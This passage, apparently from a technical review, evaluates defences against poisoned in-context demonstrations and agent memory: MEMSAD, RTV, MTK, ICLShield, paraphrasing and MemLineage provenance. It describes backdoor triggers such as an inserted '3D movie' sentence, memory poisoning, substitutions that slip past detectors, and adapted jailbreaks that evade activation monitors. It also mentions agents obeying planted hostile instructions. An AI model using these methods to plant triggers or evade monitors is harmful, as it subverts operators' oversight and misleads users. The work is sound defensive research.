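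The proof also assumes that the harmless entry closest to the target query scores near the detection threshold, which may be false for a rare topic. Suppose harmless entries usually have a best match of 0.60, so the threshold is 0.70, but the closest one to a query about a rare topic has a similarity of only 0.30. A planted entry with a similarity of 0.50 is closer by 0.20, which satisfies the stated condition, but its score can be well below 0.70.

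Gowda tested MEMSAD on a memory of 1,000 synthetic entries. The attacks were AgentPoison, the query-only attack by Dong, Xu and colleagues, and InjecMEM, which plants entries through a single interaction:

| Attack | Target queries that retrieved poison, no defence | Planted entries detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, threshold set without trigger queries | 100% | 0% | 0.87 |
| AgentPoison, threshold set with trigger queries | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
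| Query-only attack | 14% | 40% | 0.91 |
| InjecMEM | 7% | 20% | 0.82 |

MEMSAD raised no false alarms, and its true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.4%. But it caught AgentPoison only after Gowda calibrated it with queries that contained the trigger, which a defender wouldn't normally have in advance. The other detection rates come from just 10 and 15 planted entries. In the paper's other tests, which used different settings, MEMSAD caught 80% to 100% of the query-only attack's entries.

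A combination of alternatives to MEMSAD caught every attack with no false alarms. One of them, which puts a hidden statistical mark on legitimate entries, did so alone. This marking method fails if the system stores entries automatically and marks the poisoned ones too.

The theorem covers smooth changes to an embedding, but an attacker edits words, and some word substitutions leave the embedding almost the same. Gowda proves that such edits barely affect retrieval. After an average of four or five substitutions per entry, the agent retrieved the planted entries as often as before, and 80% to 100% of them escaped detection.

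The substitutions are less powerful than these figures suggest. An edit that leaves the embedding unchanged also leaves MEMSAD's score unchanged, so it can't hide an entry that scores far above the threshold. In the main test, MEMSAD missed 60% to 100% of the entries without any substitutions, unless the threshold was set with trigger queries. The edits are a greater threat to filters that search for particular words.

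The results also conflict with the guarantee. Gowda reports that the query-only attack still met the condition for certain detection after the substitutions, with a gap of 0.13 when 0.08 was required, yet 80% of its entries escaped detection. The 0.13 may be an average, with smaller gaps for individual entries, but if it isn't, the guarantee failed.

Gowda also built a version that compares short sequences of letters as well as embeddings. It raised detection of InjecMEM from 20% to 60%, and from 0% to 40% after substitutions. An attacker who plants many entries would still get some through.

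### Tests against adapted attacks

The best evidence on adaptive attacks against activation detectors comes from work on jailbreaks. JBShield is a detector that uses two signals in a model's activations, and its reported attack success rate was 0% in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) adapted an attack to it. On Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% of the time in the strongest. When they recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples, the attack still succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time.

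Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called RTV. It reads activations at three layers and five token positions and uses Mahalanobis distance to compare them with those of ordinary harmless and harmful prompts. RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 against the attack that had beaten JBShield. It detected all 164 of the attack's prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate and 81% of them at 1%.

The best attack adapted to RTV succeeded 7% of the time and took about 13 times as much computation. The paper attributes this to a conflict between making the model comply and keeping its activations normal, which supports the argument that hiding an attack makes it harder. But RTV caught only 58% of the prompts from PAIR, an older attack that uses a language model to write natural-sounding jailbreaks and wasn't adapted to RTV. All the tests used one model.

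Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, along with their own detector, MTK. They set the thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts and adapted a separate attack to each detector. The table shows detection rates:

| Detector | Standard attack | Adapted attack, Llama 2 | Adapted attack, Vicuna |
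|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

The adapted attacks still worked as jailbreaks. Against the four older detectors, they avoided detection and got a harmful answer in 48% to 78% of tests on Llama 2 and 81% to 92% on Vicuna. Against MTK, the rates were 17% on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna.

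MTK tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and its score is hard to optimise against directly. This difficulty may mean that MTK is more robust, or that Zhang and colleagues didn't find the best attack. So far, the only adapted attacks on MTK and RTV come from each method's own inventors. JBShield also looked strong until people other than its inventors tested it.

The attackers in these tests had full access to the model and the detector. Someone who plants demonstrations may not know which model will process them or which other examples will be in the prompt, so adapting the attack would be harder. On the other hand, a jailbreak has to overcome a model's training to refuse, which creates the conflict that RTV exploits. ICLAttack only has to make a model label a positive review negative, so a detector like RTV might have nothing unusual to measure.

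## False alarms and alternatives to deletion

In the tests of adapted jailbreaks, most thresholds allowed false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts. Nearly everything a real system retrieves is clean, so a monitor with that false-alarm rate will usually remove many clean examples for each poisoned one.

### How often a flag is right

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f and the share of examples that are poisoned, π:

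precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

A-MemGuard, which compares what an agent would do with each record, caught about 76% of poisoned records in one test and wrongly flagged about 45% of clean ones. If an agent retrieved 100,000 records and 100 were poisoned, the detector would flag about 76 poisoned records and about 45,000 clean ones, so only about 0.17% of its flags would be right. A person who spent 30 seconds checking each flag would take about five hours, on average, to find one poisoned record.

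With a false-alarm rate of 1% and the same detection rate, the detector would raise 999 false alarms. About 7% of its flags would be correct, and finding each poisoned record would take about seven minutes. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.076%, or one clean record in 1,300. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, a test would need about 4,000 clean records, even if the detector raised no false alarms on them.

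Precision is much higher when poison is common. In the MemoryGraft experiment, planted records made up nearly half of what the agent retrieved. A detector that kept its 76% and 45% rates there would be right in about 63% of its flags. (A-MemGuard might not keep them, because it relies on most of the retrieved records being clean.)

An operator could also require two detectors to flag the same record. If each catches 76% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and their errors are independent, both will flag 58% of poisoned records, and about 85% of the records they both flag will be poisoned. But detectors often make the same mistakes. The review from Glasgow has improbable wording and probably an unusual embedding, so a perplexity filter and an embedding detector might both flag it.

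With a 5% false-alarm rate for each example, a monitor that rejects any prompt containing a flagged example would reject about 23% of clean five-example prompts. Deleting only the flagged example does less damage, but at 7% precision, deletion helps on average only if a poisoned example does more than 13 times as much harm as a clean one does good. At 0.17% precision, the harm must be more than about 590 times as large.

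### What memory defences cost in ordinary use

Bhowmik measured these costs in September 2026 by running an agent on conversations that contained no attacks. The agent used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and answered 255 questions about five long conversations. Bhowmik ran each defence three times:

| Defence | What it blocks | False alarms | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Turns with typical injection phrases | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% |
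| Provenance check | Turns that don't come from the user | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | Turns that a language model finds suspicious | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | 1.5% |
| Retrieval filter | Memories that a language model distrusts | 169 of 7,650 memories (2.2%) | 3.0% |

The provenance check could not have raised a false alarm, because the conversations didn't record where each turn came from and the software treated every turn as the user's. Together, the four defences increased the number of tokens by 4.5%.

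The retrieval filter was poor at choosing which memories to drop. An annotator who couldn't see the agent's answers examined 50 of the dropped memories, and Bhowmik settled four unclear cases. Only two of the drops had any justification in the text. Another 26 removed a memory relevant to the question, and in three of those cases the agent answered correctly without the filter and incorrectly with it. The filter also repeated its mistakes, dropping each rejected memory 2.4 times on average.

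Even so, the filter had no measurable effect on overall accuracy. The change was +0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +3.8), so there could have been a small loss. Small changes are hard to measure because the agent doesn't build exactly the same memory each time. On one conversation, accuracy rose by six points with sanitisation and nine with the provenance check, though neither had blocked anything. Accuracy also rose by 4.7 points with anomaly detection, which Bhowmik sensibly doesn't count as a benefit.

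Losing a few clean examples may not matter much on easy classification tasks. In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) replaced half of a pool of demonstrations with irrelevant examples. Llama 2 7B lost only about 4% to 6% of its original accuracy, averaged over six tasks.

Average accuracy can hide a drop in accuracy for one group, though. If a monitor deletes every review written in Scots, the cinema website's classifier may get worse at classifying Scots reviews, and a test set with only three of them won't show it.

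False alarms can do much more harm when an agent needs the flagged text to finish its work. Bhowmik cites a result from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injections, in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success rate on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

### Paraphrasing the demonstrations

A defender who can't tell which examples are poisoned can rewrite all of them. He and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the demonstrations that their ICLPoison attack had altered, then gave the paraphrases to Llama2-7B. These are the accuracies on SST-2 film reviews:

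| Demonstrations | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.6% | 83.1% |
| Random labels | 82.1% | 85.4% |
| Words swapped for synonyms | 18.5% | 52.1% |
| Characters changed | 26.8% | 60.2% |
| Tokens added at the end (suffix) | 20.4% | 80.2% |

Paraphrasing recovered about 88% of the accuracy lost to suffixes but only 48% of the accuracy lost to synonym swaps. A suffix adds stray tokens that paraphrasing can drop without changing the text's meaning. But if a synonym swap has reversed a review's meaning, a good paraphrase preserves the reversed meaning, and the label is still wrong. With two possible labels, an accuracy of 52.1% is about what guessing would achieve.

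On the other four collections, paraphrasing again gave much better results against suffixes than against synonym swaps. It therefore works best on the edits that a perplexity filter is also most likely to catch. Its advantage over the filter is that it needs no threshold, and a false alarm can't remove an honest example.

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy on clean film reviews by 5.5 points. On the other collections, the change ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 2.4. The paraphraser, GPT-4, was also a much stronger model than the one it protected. It scored 81.5% on film reviews even with the synonym swaps left in, so a business willing to call it for every demonstration could get better results by having it classify the reviews.

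### Back-translation

Back-translation rewrites a text by translating it into another language and back. Ren and colleagues tested it against ICLAttack and BadChain. Across the open models, it lowered the attack success rate by an average of only 3.06 percentage points, slightly less than ONION's word deletion did.

The effect of back-translation depended on the model and task. On film reviews, it cut ICLAttack's success rate from 93.3% to 66.6% with LLaMA2-7B but raised it from 33.7% to 39.3% with GPT-NEO-2.7B. BadChain's success rate on everyday-knowledge questions also rose, from 29.2% to 34.7% with LLaMA3-8B.

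Ren and colleagues suggest that translation preserves the trigger's meaning and that the model may respond to other sentences with a similar meaning. "I watched this 3D movie" might come back as "I saw this film in 3D". If translation changes the demonstrations and the query in the same way, the connection between them remains. Translation should also preserve BadChain's extra multiplication, since that is part of the content.

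Back-translation did better against a similar trigger when the attacker had trained the backdoor into the model. Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, tested triggers such as the 3D sentence on a poisoned Llama 2 7B. On film reviews, back-translation cut the attack's success rate from 99.0% to 50.0%. It may have helped more in that attack because a translated query no longer matches the exact wording the model learned in training.

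### The theory behind ICLShield

Ren and colleagues' own defence, ICLShield, keeps the suspicious demonstrations and adds clean ones to outweigh them. Their theory treats the model as choosing between two explanations of the prompt. One is the real task, θ₁, such as judging the sentiment of a review. The other is the attack, θ₂, such as answering "negative" when the 3D sentence appears. A limit on the attack's success follows in four steps:

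1. Assume that the model always answers correctly if it adopts θ₁ and always gives the attacker's answer if it adopts θ₂. For a query x̂ that contains the trigger, the attack then succeeds with probability P(θ₂ | S, x̂), where S is the set of demonstrations.
2. Assume that, on average, the query doesn't change the model's preference between the two explanations. The probability then becomes P(θ₂ | S).
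3. Let R = P(θ₁ | S) / P(θ₂ | S). The two probabilities add up to 1, so P(θ₂ | S) = 1 / (R + 1).
4. Use Bayes' rule to work out R from m poisoned and n clean demonstrations:

R = R₀ × aᵐ × bⁿ

R₀ is the ratio before the model has read any demonstrations. The factor a is the probability of a poisoned example's label under the real task, divided by its probability under the attack. The factor b is the same ratio for a clean example. Ren and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds with probability at most 1 / (R + 1).

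Suppose R₀ is 1, a is 0.2 and b is 1.5. With two poisoned and three clean examples, R is 0.2² × 1.5³ = 0.135, and the limit is 0.88. If the number of clean examples increases to nine, R rises to 1.54 and the limit falls to 0.39. With fourteen, the limit is 0.08. Each extra poisoned example takes about four more clean ones to offset, because it divides R by 5 and 1.5⁴ is about 5.

### Testing the assumptions

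The second step is doubtful because attacked queries differ from ordinary ones. They all contain the trigger, and a model that has seen the 3D sentence in several demonstrations may take its appearance in the query as a sign that θ₂ applies. Bayes' rule would then multiply R by another factor:

P(x̂ | θ₁, S) / P(x̂ | θ₂, S)

If such a query is five times as likely under the attack explanation, this factor is 0.2. In the example with nine clean demonstrations, R then falls from 1.54 to 0.31 and the success probability rises from 0.39 to 0.76, so the supposed limit no longer holds.

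Ren and colleagues' proof also assumes that the probabilities of the two explanations vary independently from query to query. If they vary, they can't be independent, because they add up to 1 and one falls whenever the other rises. The error matters little, because the averaging assumption in the second step gives the same formula directly. But the formula then describes the average success rate over queries, and the attack can succeed more often than that on some of them.

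Clean-label poisoning is a more serious problem for the theory. ICLAttack's labels are correct, so the real task predicts them almost as well as the attack does, and *a* should be close to 1. Under the formula, the poisoned reviews would then be nearly harmless, yet the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time on LLaMA2-7B. The evidence for the attack is in the inputs, where the same sentence keeps appearing in negative reviews. The proof leaves this evidence out because it conditions on the inputs and measures only how well each explanation predicts the labels.

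Ordinary clean examples may also have less effect than the formula suggests. A model with a perfect backdoor behaves normally when there is no trigger, so a clean review without the trigger fits both explanations equally well. b is then 1, and adding such reviews has no effect. A positive review that contains the 3D sentence would be much more useful, because it contradicts the attack. Ren and colleagues use a related argument to recommend clean examples that resemble the trigger.

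### What ICLShield achieves

ICLShield picks half of its extra examples for their similarity to the poisoned prompt, since the defender doesn't know the trigger. For the other half, it picks the examples whose correct labels get the highest confidence from the model when it is given that prompt. Six extra examples gave a good balance between protection and prompt length.

On average, ICLShield lowered the attack success rate of open models by 29 percentage points, about ten times as much as back-translation. The table shows some of the results for ICLAttack:

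| Task and model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LLaMA2-7B | 93.3% | 33.1% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Film reviews, LLaMA3-8B | 47.6% | 17.2% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Film reviews, OPT-66B | 100% | 76.4% | 87.6% | 68.6% |
| News topics, GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.4% | 9.3% | 69.1% | 51.9% |
| News topics, GPT-4o | 11.8% | 2.3% | 89.5% | 88.9% |

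Ren and colleagues had no access to GPT-4o's embeddings or probabilities, so they used open models to choose the examples for it. ICLShield also reduced BadChain's success rate on arithmetic problems from 86.3% to 14.9% with LLaMA2-7B, but only from 98.3% to 64.3% with LLaMA3-8B.

On news topics, GPT-NeoX-20B's accuracy on ordinary queries fell by 17 points, while attack success fell by 11. If a hijacked answer and an ordinary mistake are equally harmful, this trade-off is worthwhile only when more than about 60% of queries contain the trigger. The cause of the accuracy loss is unclear. Examples chosen for their similarity to the poisoned ones may come mostly from one class and bias the model towards it.

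Simply adding clean examples seems to account for most of ICLShield's benefit. On film reviews with GPT-NEO-1.3B, ICLShield cut the attack success rate from 92.2% to 36.0%. Using randomly chosen clean examples instead left the rate only about nine points higher.

ICLShield needs a supply of examples that the defender trusts. If 10% of that supply is poisoned, six random picks include at least one poisoned example 47% of the time. Picking by similarity could be worse, because an attacker's other planted examples are likely to resemble those already in the prompt. If the cinema website has six trusted reviews, it can use those in the prompt instead of the suspicious ones. Dilution makes more sense for an agent whose memory holds useful cases that no trusted collection covers.

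### Where to put the clean examples

ICLShield's formula gives the same answer whatever the order of the demonstrations, but order can matter a great deal. Zhou and colleagues added clean examples before or after those altered by GGI, their attack that makes a model call every review positive. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy on negative reviews the model recovered. The second collection is Rotten Tomatoes, also made up of film reviews:

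| Model | SST-2, clean first | SST-2, clean last | Rotten Tomatoes, clean first | Rotten Tomatoes, clean last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7b | 59% | 35% | 65% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7b | 81% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| LLaMA-13b | 74% | 0% | 81% | 18% |
| LLaMA3.1-8b | 40% | 43% | 66% | 63% |

Putting the clean examples first worked better in seven of the eight cases. The newest model, LLaMA3.1-8b, showed little difference either way.

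The order had the opposite effect on jailbreaks. With four altered demonstrations, GGI got Vicuna-7b to comply with 97.2% of harmful requests. Placing clean examples first lowered this to 86.0%, while placing them just before the query lowered it to 4.3%. On LLaMA3.1-8b, the rate was 62.0% without a defence, 66.4% with the clean examples first and 9.3% with them last. Zhou and colleagues counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, so the rate would also fall if the clean examples made the model refuse everything.

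They don't explain the reversal. Perhaps the model copies the refusals it read most recently, whereas a sentiment task depends more on the pattern set by the first few examples. Without a better explanation, the website should test both orders on its own task.

### Clean examples against other attacks

Clean demonstrations can also weaken a backdoor in a model's weights. Mo and colleagues put five clean examples of each label into the prompts of their poisoned Llama 2. When the trigger was a sentence, randomly chosen clean examples cut the attack success rate on film reviews from 99.0% to 60.0%, and adding a written explanation for each label cut it to 52.9%. On a collection of questions sorted by type, the rate fell from 100% to 2.0% with random examples and 0.2% with explanations. Clean accuracy on those questions also fell, from 96.8% to 91.2% with random examples and 89.0% with explanations.

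These clean examples had to counteract behavior the model had learned in training. In a poisoned prompt, they would only have to counteract a few other demonstrations, which may be easier. But the demonstrations in Mo and colleagues' tests were all trustworthy, so the results don't show how well explanations would work beside poisoned examples. Mo and colleagues also found that clean examples similar to the query did slightly worse than random ones on film reviews. ICLShield instead selects clean examples for their similarity to the poisoned prompt.

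Yu and colleagues' method, DARD, instead adds examples altered by known attacks to the pool from which a system retrieves demonstrations. The idea comes from adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs, but DARD doesn't retrain the model. They report a 15% reduction in attack success. An operator who uses DARD alongside an input monitor would have to exempt the added examples, or the monitor might flag them.

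### Judging an example by its origin

Rewriting and dilution both work on the text of the prompt. A provenance record says where an example came from, which can matter when its text looks ordinary. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, describe an agent memory that keeps such records and uses them to restrict what the agent may do:

1. When a user, tool or agent writes an entry, the system signs it with that writer's private key and adds it to a log that makes later changes detectable.
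2. The entry gets a trust level from 0, for trusted sources such as the user, to 3, for external ones such as web pages.
3. If the agent writes an entry after reading others, the system records those as its parents. Each parent p of a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much it influenced c.
4. The new entry takes the least trusted level among the parents whose weight is above a threshold τ.
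5. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, the system checks the entries that justify it and can refuse if any of them has an untrusted origin. The agent may still use those entries to answer questions.

Suppose an agent summarises a supplier's web page, and the summary includes a false bank account number. The summary's signature is valid because the agent wrote it. But its parent link still leads back to the web page, so MemLineage would block a payment based on the summary. This addresses the problem in MemoryDojo, where agents wrote genuine records of sessions in which they had obeyed a hostile instruction.

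MemLineage stopped all three attacks in scripted tests. Signatures alone stopped only the attack in which an unregistered writer had planted the entry. Because the script fixed the behaviour of both the attacker and the agent, these tests check the rules but don't estimate real success rates. Ouyang and Hou also tested GPT-5.3-Codex with an external document that tried to cause an unauthorised action in a later session. The attack succeeded in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, although so few trials can't rule out a true success rate of up to 16% with the defence.

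Restricting actions instead of deleting entries makes false alarms less harmful. MemLineage did not interfere with any of four ordinary workflows, including two that used external documents to answer questions. Ouyang and Hou also tested 13 legitimate actions whose context mixed trusted and untrusted text. A rule that refused any sensitive action in such a context blocked all 13. A more precise rule checked the source of each value, such as the recipient of a payment, and replaced an untrusted value when a trusted one was available. It allowed nine of the 13 and blocked every value supplied by the attacker. The checks take less than a millisecond for eight retrieved entries.

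The main weakness is that the system can lose the link to an untrusted source. If it fails to record a parent, it treats the new entry as trusted by default. An attacker can also try to keep a parent's weight low by mixing in trusted material. In one scripted test with a threshold of 0.3, the system missed an external parent with a weight of 0.2. Long chains of summaries can also lose the warning. If the first summary has a weight of 0.9 and each later one has 70% of the weight before it, the fifth has a weight of only 0.22, which is below that threshold. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on entries without recorded parents, but it also blocks reminders that the user wrote directly.

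The cinema website's reviews all come from outsiders, so marking them as external wouldn't separate a poisoned review from the one from Glasgow. MemLineage's gate wouldn't help either, because labelling a review "negative" isn't a sensitive action. The website could instead record who chose each review, who labelled it and what the customer originally posted. Comparing a review with the original post would show whether somebody had later inserted "I watched this 3D movie", but wouldn't help if the attacker had posted the review with that sentence already in it.
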